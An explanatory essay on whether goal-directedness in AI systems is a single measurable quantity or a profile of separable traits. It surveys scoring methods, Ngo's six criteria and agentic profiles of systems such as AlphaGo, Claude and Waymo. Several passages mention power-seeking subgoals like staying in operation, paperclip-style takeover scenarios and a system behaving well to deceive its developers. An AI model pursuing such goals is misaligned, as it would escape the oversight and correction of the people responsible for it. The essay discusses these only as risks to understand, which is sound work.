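# Goal-directedness as a set of separable traits

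## Goal-directedness as one quantity or several

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system organises its behaviour to bring about some outcome. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists apply the idea to people and animals, and AI researchers now apply it to machines, because many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals. Some researchers treat goal-directedness as one quantity, of which a system has more or less, while others treat it as a set of traits, such as planning, flexibility and coherence, which a system can have each to a different degree.

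Correcting errors and carrying out a long sequence of steps are separate abilities, and a system can have either without the other. A thermostat has only the first. If someone opens a window and the room cools below the set temperature, the thermostat turns the heating on. That is the one thing it can do, and only the present temperature affects it. A person baking a cake by rote from a recipe has only the second. The cook carries out thirty steps in order over two hours, each of which contributes to the cake, but checks nothing along the way. If the oven is cold, the cook sets the timer anyway and takes out raw batter forty minutes later. It is not obvious which of the two is more goal-directed, and more careful measurement would not settle the question.

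### Design objectives and a system's own goals

A design objective is what designers, or natural selection, shaped a system to do well at. It can differ from what the system itself is trying to achieve, if it is trying to achieve anything. For example, a person who writes a cake recipe chooses steps that will produce a good cake, but a cook following it may only want to finish the steps. Similarly, ants maintain elaborate colonies because selection favoured ants with the right instincts, and no ant needs to have the colony's survival as a goal.

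It is easy to confuse the objective a machine was trained on with a goal of its own. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook describes a neural network that recommends videos on a platform like YouTube. Engineers train it to maximise the time users spend watching, which companies sometimes describe as user satisfaction. We could learn from company records what the engineers hoped for and what number they trained on, but not what the network itself is trying to achieve. Crook rates the network high on goal-directedness because training tailored its actions to the objective. That fairly describes its behaviour, but success at a design objective is weak evidence that a system has that objective as its own goal.

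### Measures that return one number

If goal-directedness is one quantity, it should be possible to measure it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett: ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or the right, each with probability one half. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A forecaster who ignores the cheese gives each direction a probability of ½ and earns an average log score of ln ½ = −0.69. A forecaster who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese but makes mistakes does best by putting 0.8 on the cheese side, and averages

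0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that this number has odd properties. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so 0.69 is a perfect score for one left-or-right choice but a poor one for a maze with twenty, where the maximum is 13.9. The result also depends on which outcomes the investigator chooses to look at. The measure is informative about one system in one setting, but it therefore does not put mice, people and chess programs on a common scale. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), by Xu and Rivera, gives another single number, which is the likelihood of a pattern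 of behaviour under a more goal-directed way of generating behaviours divided by its likelihood under a less goal-directed way.

A score better suited to ranking comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Large language models are AI systems that learn from text and produce it. Everitt and colleagues count a model as goal-directed to the extent that it uses the abilities it has:

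goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only with error. The researchers test the model's measuring separately to estimate how tall its towers would be if it fully used its abilities. In an invented example, random choice gives towers of 15 cm, the model could reach 18 cm with its measuring skill, and its towers average 17 cm. It scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

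Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on four tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. The goal-directedness score measured more than ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a prescribed arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, as one would expect if the scores reflected a single quantity.

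That stable order supports a single scale, but the evidence is limited. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all the tasks involve blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. The levels were also less stable than the order. Several models used their abilities fully on tasks that required only reasoning, but not on tasks that required gathering information.

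Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may score differently on each of these goals. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. If they are right, using several measures instead of one doesn't solve the problem, because measuring planning or flexibility also requires someone to specify the goal.

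### Profiles and partial order

The alternative is to record a system's level on each trait without adding the levels up, which gives a profile. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a profile for agency, a wider notion than goal-directedness, with five traits: the pursuit of goals, autonomy, the power to affect the world without help, planning, and acting for reasons. Crook uses eight traits, and rates the recommender network high on structural coherence, meaning that its parts work together, and very low on embodiment and on reflecting about its own goals. These ratings are rough estimates, but they illustrate how systems can differ in which traits are strongest as well as in how strong their traits are overall.

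Profiles still allow some rankings. Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every trait and higher on at least one. Suppose a better cook follows the same recipe but notices the cold oven and finishes the batter in a frying pan. This cook matches the rote cook in carrying out a long sequence and is far better at correcting errors, so the better cook outranks the rote cook, and also outranks the thermostat. The rule does not rank the thermostat against the rote cook. Mathematicians call a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order. Ranking every pair requires deciding how much each trait counts, and a different weighting can reverse the result.

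How often the rule fails to rank two systems depends on how closely the traits are correlated. If *n* traits were independent and no two systems tied on any of them, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems was higher on all of them would be 2^(1−*n*), which is a half for two traits and 1 in 32 for six. If the traits rose and fell together, the rule would rank every pair, and a single score would lose very little information. So someone can accept that goal-directedness has several components and still defend a single scale, if the components are closely correlated in practice.

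How agents rank in agency can also depend on the subject matter. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor, who has more agency than a lawyer when the problem is medical but less when it is legal. The paper still calls for numbers, though not necessarily a single one, because without them nobody could tell whether an attack had reduced an agent's agency.

### Four meanings of "separable"

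People who say that two traits are separable may be making any of four claims.

- The traits differ in meaning. One can describe, without contradiction, a system that has one and lacks the other. Dung holds that planning and autonomy are separate in this way, although both presuppose some minimal pursuit of goals.
- Someone has found the traits apart in a real system. Neuropsychologists call such a case a dissociation.
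- The traits are weakly correlated across many systems, so a high level of one is a poor guide to the level of the other. Traits with different meanings can fail this test. Dung, for instance, treats planning and intelligence as distinct ideas but expects long-range planning to go closely with general intelligence.
- Someone can train or remove one trait and leave the other as it was. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose separate "sliders" for how rigid an AI system's preferences are, how far it works without supervision and how persistently it pursues a goal. Each slider would shift the network's internal activity in a chosen direction while the system runs. An agent in critical infrastructure could then have high persistence and low independence. Boddy and Joseph present no experiment, so it remains open whether moving one slider would leave the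 others in place.

An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A company runs a hundred delivery robots and scores each one for planning (how many streets ahead it works out its route) and flexibility (how often it gets round a blocked street). Robots with better computers do better at both, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. By that standard, the traits are hardly separable. However, one robot with a broken camera can plan but is not flexible. It plans a complete route across the city, then stops for good at the first roadworks. The engineers can produce the same condition in any other robot by unplugging its camera. They cannot produce flexibility without planning, because a robot gets round a blocked street by planning a new route from where it stands. A single score would work well for ranking the fleet but would describe the robot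 with the broken camera poorly.

### What a dissociation can show

The reasoning about dissociations comes from the study of brain damage. When a patient passes one test and fails another, the failed test may simply be harder, so the result doesn't show that the injury destroyed one ability and spared a separate one. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Moderate damage to a single reading system explains this pattern, so there is no reason to infer that the brain reads common and rare words with different systems. Likewise, an animal or a program that passes a planning test and fails a flexibility test may have enough of some general ability for the easier test but too little for the harder one.

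A reverse case makes that explanation much less plausible. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation for a pair of patients with opposite patterns. Davies illustrates it with memory. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, the patient HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. On that evidence, long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs and something more. A later patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet performed normally on a test of learning new material. That is hard to explain if information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory.

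Two patients can show opposite patterns of performance even when they have lost the same resource. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, imagine one patient who has lost 25% of a resource such as attention and another who has lost 70%. Performance on the first task falls in proportion to the loss. Performance on the second holds up until about 30% of the resource is gone, then falls away. The mildly affected patient therefore does better on the second task than the first, and the severely affected patient does the reverse, which looks like a double dissociation. Davies, following Shallice, instead compares the patients with each other on each task. Here the mildly affected patient does better on both, so one shared resource can explain the results. It could not explain them if each patient did better than the other on one task.

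The inference from a double dissociation to separate systems still falls short of proof. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Nick Chater points out that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, yet this doesn't show that people digest the two foods with separate systems. The two processes share almost everything and differ in some small chemical detail. Davies replies that double dissociations, like evidence elsewhere in science, favour the best available explanation. Chater's objection matters less to whether goal-directedness is a scale or a profile than to claims about the layout of the mind. A profile records the level of each trait, and those levels can differ even when the traits share most of their machinery, just as a person with a peanut allergy can still eat prawns.

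A pair of patients also doesn't show how the abilities are correlated in other people. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with two men, Charlie, who has extreme scores on two measures, and Fred, who is nearer the average on both. If the measures have a correlation of 0.90, Fred can be the unusual one, because his two scores don't match the way most people's do. In their data from two large groups of neurological patients, ignoring the correlation meant missing many dissociations, especially between closely correlated measures.

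### Behaviour and internal workings

Researchers can judge a trait from what a system does or from how it works inside. Behaviour is usually easier to observe, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons not to rely on it alone. A system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and a system with some other goal may behave as expected because that serves its purpose. They had a language model navigate a grid to a target square, and trained probes, small programs that decode information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with both. The cases that follow rest on evidence from behaviour, internal workings or both.

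## Ngo's six criteria for goal-directed agency

In a 2020 report on the risks from advanced AI, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed a profile of six traits that make up "agency", a word he uses interchangeably with goal-directedness. He started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so very different AI systems could all have reason to seek power. Ngo pointed out that this holds only for systems that pursue goals in a particular way. A calculator, for example, gives correct answers but has no use for resources. He therefore wanted to know what it takes for a system to have a goal of its own, rather than just an objective it was designed to meet.

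### Three definitions Ngo found insufficient

Decision theorists often describe a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Ngo's complaint is that the framework excludes almost nothing. A construction by the AI researcher Rohin Shah shows why. Take everything a system did, call that history *h**, and define

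U(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h**, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

Anything a system does maximises some utility function. For example, a man who falls downstairs maximises a function that gives the highest value to falling in exactly that way. So we can't predict anything about what a future AI will do just from knowing that it will maximise some utility function. We could allow only simple utility functions, since one that describes a fall in full detail is as complicated as the fall, but there is no agreed way to measure simplicity.

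Ngo sees a different weakness in Dennett's prediction-based approach, the intentional stance. It works well for people and familiar machines because we already know roughly what goals they are likely to have. We don't know this about a neural network with a trillion parameters, and whether such a network has goals like ours is the question a theory of agency should answer. Adam Shimi, another AI researcher, thought Ngo was too pessimistic, because goals have to be fairly simple and so there are not that many to try. Shimi objected instead that the stance provides no way to calculate how goal-directed a system is.

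Ngo also objected that both frameworks fit poorly with systems that try to do something but do it badly, such as a beginner at chess, so he wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a "mesa-optimiser". Ngo found this definition promising but saw two problems. It is hard to say what "explicitly represents" means, or whether a human brain explicitly represents anything. The definition also fails to distinguish people, who plan, from gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments that each slightly reduce its error.

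### The six traits

Ngo instead lists the abilities that a goal-directed system applies. For each one, he describes what a system without it might be like.

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An AI that learned from abstract, third-person data could have an excellent model of the world that leaves out the AI and its outputs. Ngo suggests that an advanced model of language or physics might be like this.
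- Planning: the system considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system would have little of this trait if it only considered plans of the form "solve this subproblem, then that one". People are able to plan but don't always do it, and Ngo remarks that they often consider only things they have seen others do.
- Consequentialism: the system decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes. People have this trait only in part, because they also follow rules, such as keeping a promise when breaking it would do more good. A reader of the report added that people often act from habit, instinct or imitation.
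- Scale: effects that are far away in space or time influence the system's choices. An agent that cares only about small-scale events may ignore the long-term effects of what it does. AI systems always learn in small environments, so Ngo thinks that they would have to generalise from these to acquire large-scale goals.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards carrying out the single plan that it judges best. A person torn between impulse and considered judgement lacks coherence, and so does a person whose goals keep changing. Ngo does not require a goal to last forever, but it has to last for more than a few minutes.
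- Flexibility: the system adapts its plans when circumstances change. A system might lack this trait if its first plan was usually good enough, or if planning took time away from acting. Ngo calls the resulting behaviour "sphexish", after *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasps known for repeating a fixed routine when an experimenter disturbs it. He also imagines a group of AIs that make a plan together and leave one member to carry it out. That member can follow the plan but can't rethink it very well.

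Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo offers the list as a starting point that is neither precise nor complete.

Ngo applied the criteria to several systems by judgement, without measuring anything. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around congestion, and it may have slight amounts of other traits. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. People can rank high on scale, since some hope to influence the whole world for centuries, but they fall short on consequentialism and coherence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) as traditionally conceived, an AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, has all six traits.

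The navigator's rating depends on what counts as a wide range of plans. A navigator compares far more routes than any driver could, but every plan it considers is a route, and a basic one will never suggest postponing the trip.

Ngo thinks an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, could lack either planning or consequentialism. One critic replied that people might ask an oracle about long-term action, and it would then have to plan on their behalf. For example, if a city asks how to halve its road deaths in ten years, the oracle has to compare plans for the city by their outcomes to answer well. But it may choose its answer because the answer is accurate, without considering what will happen once the city acts on it. Ngo's definitions concern how a system chooses its own actions, and such an oracle doesn't use its ability to plan for that.

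### Which traits presuppose others

A reader asked Ngo whether a system has to plan before it can be a consequentialist. His definitions require it to have at least two options, because consequentialism is a way of choosing among plans, but the plans can be very short. A chess program that looks one move ahead and picks the best resulting position chooses by outcomes while hardly planning. A system can also plan without being a consequentialist. Shah mentions an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter A. Such an agent could make thousands of ten-step plans and then choose one because its actions begin with A.

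Scale, by contrast, means nothing without some sensitivity to outcomes. Suppose an agent gives a plan the value

V = Σ *w*(*t*) *u*(*t*),

where *u*(*t*) is how good the plan's effects are in year *t* and *w*(*t*) is how much the agent cares about that year. The agent's scale in time is how far ahead *w*(*t*) is still large enough to change its choices. If *w*(*t*) = 0.5^*t*, an effect ten years away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. If *w*(*t*) = 0.99^*t*, it counts for about 90% as much. For an agent that chooses by spelling, the weights make no difference. But an agent need not choose *mainly* by outcomes to have a large scale. An engineer who follows rules in almost everything may still refuse to bury waste that will leak in a thousand years.

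Ngo defines coherence as unity in carrying out a plan and flexibility as the ability to change it, so both require a plan. A thermostat has no plan, so it is not flexible in his sense even though it corrects the temperature. Self-awareness is the most independent of the six criteria, although an agent that plans needs some idea of what its own actions will do.

If each trait were simply present or absent, six independent traits would allow 64 profiles. Suppose instead that consequentialism, coherence and flexibility all require planning (counting a one-step plan as planning), and that scale requires consequentialism. That leaves 26 profiles, 2 without planning, where only self-awareness can vary, and 24 with it. Systems can still differ in many ways, but these dependencies rule out some double dissociations. As with the delivery robots, planning can occur without flexibility, but flexibility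 can't occur without planning.

Shimi made a related objection, that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together seem to describe an optimiser in disguise, because a system with all three searches through plans for one that does well on some objective. Ngo had split the optimiser into parts but still needed an objective by which the system judges outcomes. Ngo agreed that much remained to be clarified. He replied that his definition depends less on the system representing an objective and more on its representing the values of its choices, but said he did not know how much of an improvement this was.

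The two do differ. Someone choosing between two flats can be sure that the second is better without having a formula that ranks all flats. Similarly, a network might represent one plan as better than another without containing any general objective. But as Shimi pointed out, Ngo doesn't explain where those values come from. Shimi preferred the older definition because the same weakness is easier to see there.

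### Large-scale goals and large-scale thinking

A reader raised a different challenge to Ngo's trait of scale, arguing that a system hardly needs large-scale goals to be dangerous if modest goals can lead it to seize power. The reader cited two of the best-known thought experiments about AI risk. In one, people ask an AI to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was unproved at the time, and the AI turns the Solar System into computing equipment for the task. In the other, an AI that manages a factory turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips.

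Ngo answered that these stories skip the most important step, which is how anyone gives an AI a goal. Suppose engineers reward an AI whenever it solves a mathematical problem, and all it can do during training is think. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means, or the goal of solving them by thinking. Both goals fit the training equally well, but he would call only the first large-scale.

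Ngo conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad term, because it describes how an agent thinks about a goal as well as the goal itself. If he wanted to put a cup on a table and found that he first had to bring about world peace, he would give up because the goal never extended to such cases, not because his values are especially safe. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more likely that one arrives, but most people don't consider this because they are thinking "get a coffee" and not "make it as probable as possible that I have coffee". Ngo suggested that an AI might think this way about all its goals.

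Another reader would have called this a difference in agency rather than goals. Two systems might both want to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the one that takes over the galaxy first has considered far more kinds of plan. The objection is good because the exchange combined two traits that can occur separately, caring about distant effects and considering many kinds of plan. A gardener who plants oaks for the next century cares about distant effects but considers only gardening. Someone who would lie, steal and bribe to get a coffee in the next five minutes will consider almost any means, without caring about anything distant. Ngo's original definition of scale covers only the gardener. His reply describes something closer to the range of plans an agent considers, which belongs under planning.

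### Whether agency comes with intelligence

Ngo argues that agency consists of abilities that develop only if training selects for them, and that it does not simply emerge as systems become more intelligent. He can imagine language models improving until they answer questions that no person can, while still having none of the six traits. He compares such models to the human visual system, which does very useful work but is not very goal-directed in its own right.

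He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills that seem most complex to people are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. By this reasoning, it may be easier to build an AI that does scientific research than one that has goals and desires. Understanding the world and changing it may seem closely linked only because evolution selected our ancestors for their ability to act.

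Ngo also gives arguments on the other side. People developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended environment, and AI may have to develop it in the same way. In a complex simulated world, agents that think about the long-term effects of their actions will usually do better, so training will favour them. Competition would strengthen this effect, because each agent would gain from planning further ahead than its rivals. However, Ngo finds the overall effect of interaction between many agents very hard to predict, since in people it also led to altruism.

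Companies also have commercial reasons to build more agentic systems. A system that wants to help its users understand the world might be much more useful than one that only answers their questions accurately. And a company can't hand over long tasks, such as running a business, to a system that ignores long-term consequences. Finally, a system that can modify itself would have reason to become more agentic, since this would help it achieve its goals.

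These arguments are compatible with the claim that agency needs selection, because they give reasons to expect developers to select for it. Developers have since begun to train language models to work as agents. If agency needs selection, developers could choose to avoid it, at least for some kinds of work. One critic doubted that this would help for long, because others can make a system without agency part of one that has it. For example, a simple trading program could query a superintelligent oracle for ways to maximise its profits, then carry out the recommendations.

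### Groups of agents

Ngo's definitions don't limit the six traits to a single neural network, and he applies them to groups too. A group whose members learned mainly to cooperate may be goal-directed even if no member is highly goal-directed. If their training involved competition, the group will probably be less coherent, and its members may be more inclined to seek short-term influence. He gives the example of humanity, which gained control of the world over thousands of years without a common plan, as many individuals each tried to extend their own influence.

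A group whose members specialise in different skills could be much more agentic than any single member, and it might be safer to use only some of them at a time. If the members are all copies of one agent, Ngo expects them to understand each other well and largely share goals, so studying the original agent might be enough to predict how goal-directed the group will be.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about that last idea. It tested teams of agents, all running on the same model, on software and consulting tasks. In most tests the teams did worse on safety goals than a single agent, partly because agents kept to their own subtasks and ignored problems elsewhere. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for overall safety and give the team a written safety specification. The experiments did not measure goal-directedness,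 but they show that a group of copies can behave quite differently from a single agent.

### Five properties from the wider literature

Shimi, Campolo and Collman later reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have written about goal-directedness. They identified five properties that a good definition should account for, without claiming that all five are essential. Most of these concern when it makes sense to ascribe a goal to a system and what behaviour to expect as a result, whereas Ngo's traits mostly concern the thinking that produces the behaviour.

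| Property | What it asks of a definition | Nearest of Ngo's traits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Not every utility function counts as a goal | None |
| Explainability | The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goals predict its behaviour, compared with a mechanical explanation | None |
| Generalisation | More goal-directed systems adapt better to a changed environment | Flexibility |
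| Far-sightedness | More goal-directed systems have goals with longer timescales | Scale |
| Efficiency | More goal-directed systems move faster towards their goals | Planning, consequentialism and flexibility together |

Efficiency here is different from the ability to eventually reach the goal, of which the reviewers require only a minimum. For example, a weak chess player can be trying to win just as much as a strong one.

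The comparison also suggests that far-sightedness and self-awareness are specific to Ngo's purposes. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found far-sightedness almost only in writing on AI safety. Dennett and the psychologists they read would call a system goal-directed even if it looked only a few seconds ahead. Ngo was the only author they found who made self-awareness a condition of goal-directedness.

The reviewers mainly criticised Ngo for explaining how goal-directedness arises but giving little help in predicting what a goal-directed system will do. Ngo replied that nobody had an AGI whose behaviour they could study, so the practical question was whether training would produce a goal-directed one. He added that observing a system would not be enough if it behaved well in order to deceive its developers, and that developers who built a dangerously goal-directed system would need to know what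 had made it so in order to change the training. Shimi answered that before researchers study how training produces goal-directedness, they need a definition they can check a given system against. Ngo thought the two kinds of work have to proceed together.

### How Ngo's view has changed

In the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) described the six traits as sliders, any of which might be set low. Filan contrasted this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that there is only one natural way for a system to shape the world coherently. Ngo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about the most intelligent systems. Ngo argued that such a system works out intermediate steps towards its goals, and that it becomes increasingly unnatural for it to leave people out of this reasoning. He added that it also generalises readily, so it is hard to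 keep it from turning a small goal into a much larger one.

Ngo questioned whether these traits are as closely correlated in systems only somewhat better than people as in far more capable ones. Evolution made people good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, but not especially good at mathematics. AI systems might have the opposite strengths, and surpass people at useful research before surpassing them at seeking power. On this view, the traits can vary separately over much of their range but move together near the top.

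By the time of the interview, Ngo had become less optimistic about myopic training, which aims to produce systems that don't look far ahead. In 2020 he had mentioned it as a way to restrict planning. He now thought that a highly competent system must have come under pressure to achieve things over long periods, and he had seen no method of applying that pressure without also giving the system long-term goals. He was also using the term "mesa-optimiser" less, because it suggests a sharp line between the reward used in training and the goals of the finished system. He expected real systems to fall somewhere between following the reward and ignoring it.

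Ngo has since moved further from the picture of an agent as one system with one plan. In what he calls coalitional agency, an agent is a set of subagents that have their own goals and bargain with each other. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he holds that the principles of agency are "scale-free", and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve research on AI. "Scale-free" means that the same principles apply to the parts of a mind, a person or a country, and is unrelated to scale as one of the six traits.

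Viewing agents as coalitions changes the role of coherence more than that of the other criteria. In Ngo's 2020 account, a person with conflicting goals was less coherent. If agents are coalitions, some conflict is normal, and an agent becomes coherent when its parts make bargains and keep them. Ngo compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the benefits of central power. He describes the idea as speculative and hopes to define it formally.

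## Agentic profiles: four AI systems scored on four dimensions

Ngo described his six traits without scoring any system on them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind scored systems on a different list of traits in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They compared seven definitions of an AI agent that computer scientists had published since 1995, drew four traits from them, and gave each trait levels from 0 to 5. They call a system's four levels its "agentic profile". Their list differs from Ngo's in large part because they wanted to help governments and companies decide which safeguards a system needs.

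### The four traits and their levels

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much a system can affect its environment, taking into account how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how complicated the system's goals can be, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. The autonomy levels are adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars.

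| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy (examples) | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as people dictate | Can only observe | No goal | No useful ability |
| 1 | Does one task alone | Limited control of a simulated world | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks while a person stands ready to take over | Limited influence through people | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A family of similar tasks |
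| 3 | Does most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Limited control of physical things | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several different kinds of task |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Substantial control of physical things | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most human cognitive tasks |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Near-total control of a physical environment | Also sets its own goals | All human cognitive tasks |

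Efficacy combines two judgements. The first is the system's degree of control, which can be limited (1), substantial (2) or near-total (3). The second is the kind of environment, which can be simulated (1), mediated, meaning that people have to act on the system's output (2), or physical (3). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the results in a grid, and a simple formula reproduces it:

efficacy = control + environment − 1.

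A system that can only observe scores 0 in all three environments. Under this rule, limited control of physical things gets the same score as near-total control of a simulated world. Software that transfers money or deletes files doesn't fit well into any of the environments, because it has real effects without moving physical objects or needing a person to act for it.

### Four systems and their scores

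Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, with tools such as web browser control; and Waymo's self-driving car. The last three columns show each system's total score with equal weights, with generality counted double, and with generality counted triple.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Equal weights | Generality × 2 | Generality × 3 |
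|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

The scores are judgements from 2025, each supported by a few sentences of reasoning but no tests. Newer systems or versions have since superseded all four systems. Some scores could easily have been different. For example, AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy because it can't change the rules of Go, but someone who counted mastery of the game as near-total control of a simulated world would give it 3.

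Under Dung's rule, a system can rank above another only if it scores at least as high on every trait. The rule ranks Claude above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo above AlphaGo, but leaves the other three pairs unranked. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on the other three traits. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude are both more general than Waymo, but Waymo equals or beats them on the other three traits. If the four traits were independent and no two systems tied, the rule would rank one pair in eight on average. Here it ranks half of them, but the four systems were chosen as illustrations, so we can infer little about how closely the traits are correlated in general.

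Ranking the remaining pairs requires weights. With equal weights, Waymo comes first with 14, ahead of Claude with 13. If generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads by 19 to 18. ChatGPT-3.5, by contrast, overtakes Waymo only if generality counts more than five times as much as each other trait. Someone worried about unemployment might weight generality heavily, because a more general system could replace workers in more occupations. Someone worried about road deaths would give more weight to efficacy.

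Adding the scores is questionable whatever the weights. The levels are ordinal, so they give an order but not distances, like finishing places in a race. Nothing in the definitions makes the step from 2 to 3 in generality the same size as the step from 3 to 4 in autonomy. If we renumbered the generality levels as 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, their definitions and order would stay the same, but Claude would now beat Waymo by 15 to 14 with equal weights. Dung's rule would give the same results, because it uses only the order. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never add the four scores, although their efficacy levels combine two ordinal judgements. They accept that the grid may need different weightings for different uses.

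### What the scores measure, compared with Ngo's traits

Of the four traits, only goal complexity clearly overlaps with Ngo's list. Breaking a goal into ordered subgoals is planning, and changing approach when circumstances change is flexibility. None of the four traits corresponds to self-awareness, consequentialism or coherence. Goal complexity still differs from planning. AlphaGo searches through many possible sequences of moves, but it scores only 2 for goal complexity because winning the game is a single goal.

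A high score for goal complexity doesn't show that the system worked out the subgoals itself. Waymo gets 4 because it balances safety, speed and comfort while it plans routes, avoids obstacles and obeys traffic rules. Its engineers may have divided driving into these parts. The score measures how well the car meets a complicated design objective, which is useful for a regulator to know.

Autonomy and efficacy depend heavily on a system's circumstances. If a hospital suspends a surgeon, the surgeon immediately loses most of both but can plan an operation as well as before. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar case for AI, in which an agent's autonomy varies while its model, tools and computer stay the same. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In the least autonomous version, the user plans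 the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarises reports. In a middle version, the agent plans and does the work, consulting the user along the way. In the most autonomous version, the user can only monitor the agent. The developer chooses between these versions, so autonomy is partly a design decision.

An agent's tools can vary separately from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. It has high autonomy but little power. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more power and less autonomy. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, makes the same distinction between a system's configuration, which determines its autonomy, and its tools, which determine the actions it can take.

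Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show that people change the agent's autonomy as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was smooth rather than jumping at each new model release, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A single autonomy level would not show that they approved individual steps less often but interrupted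 more.

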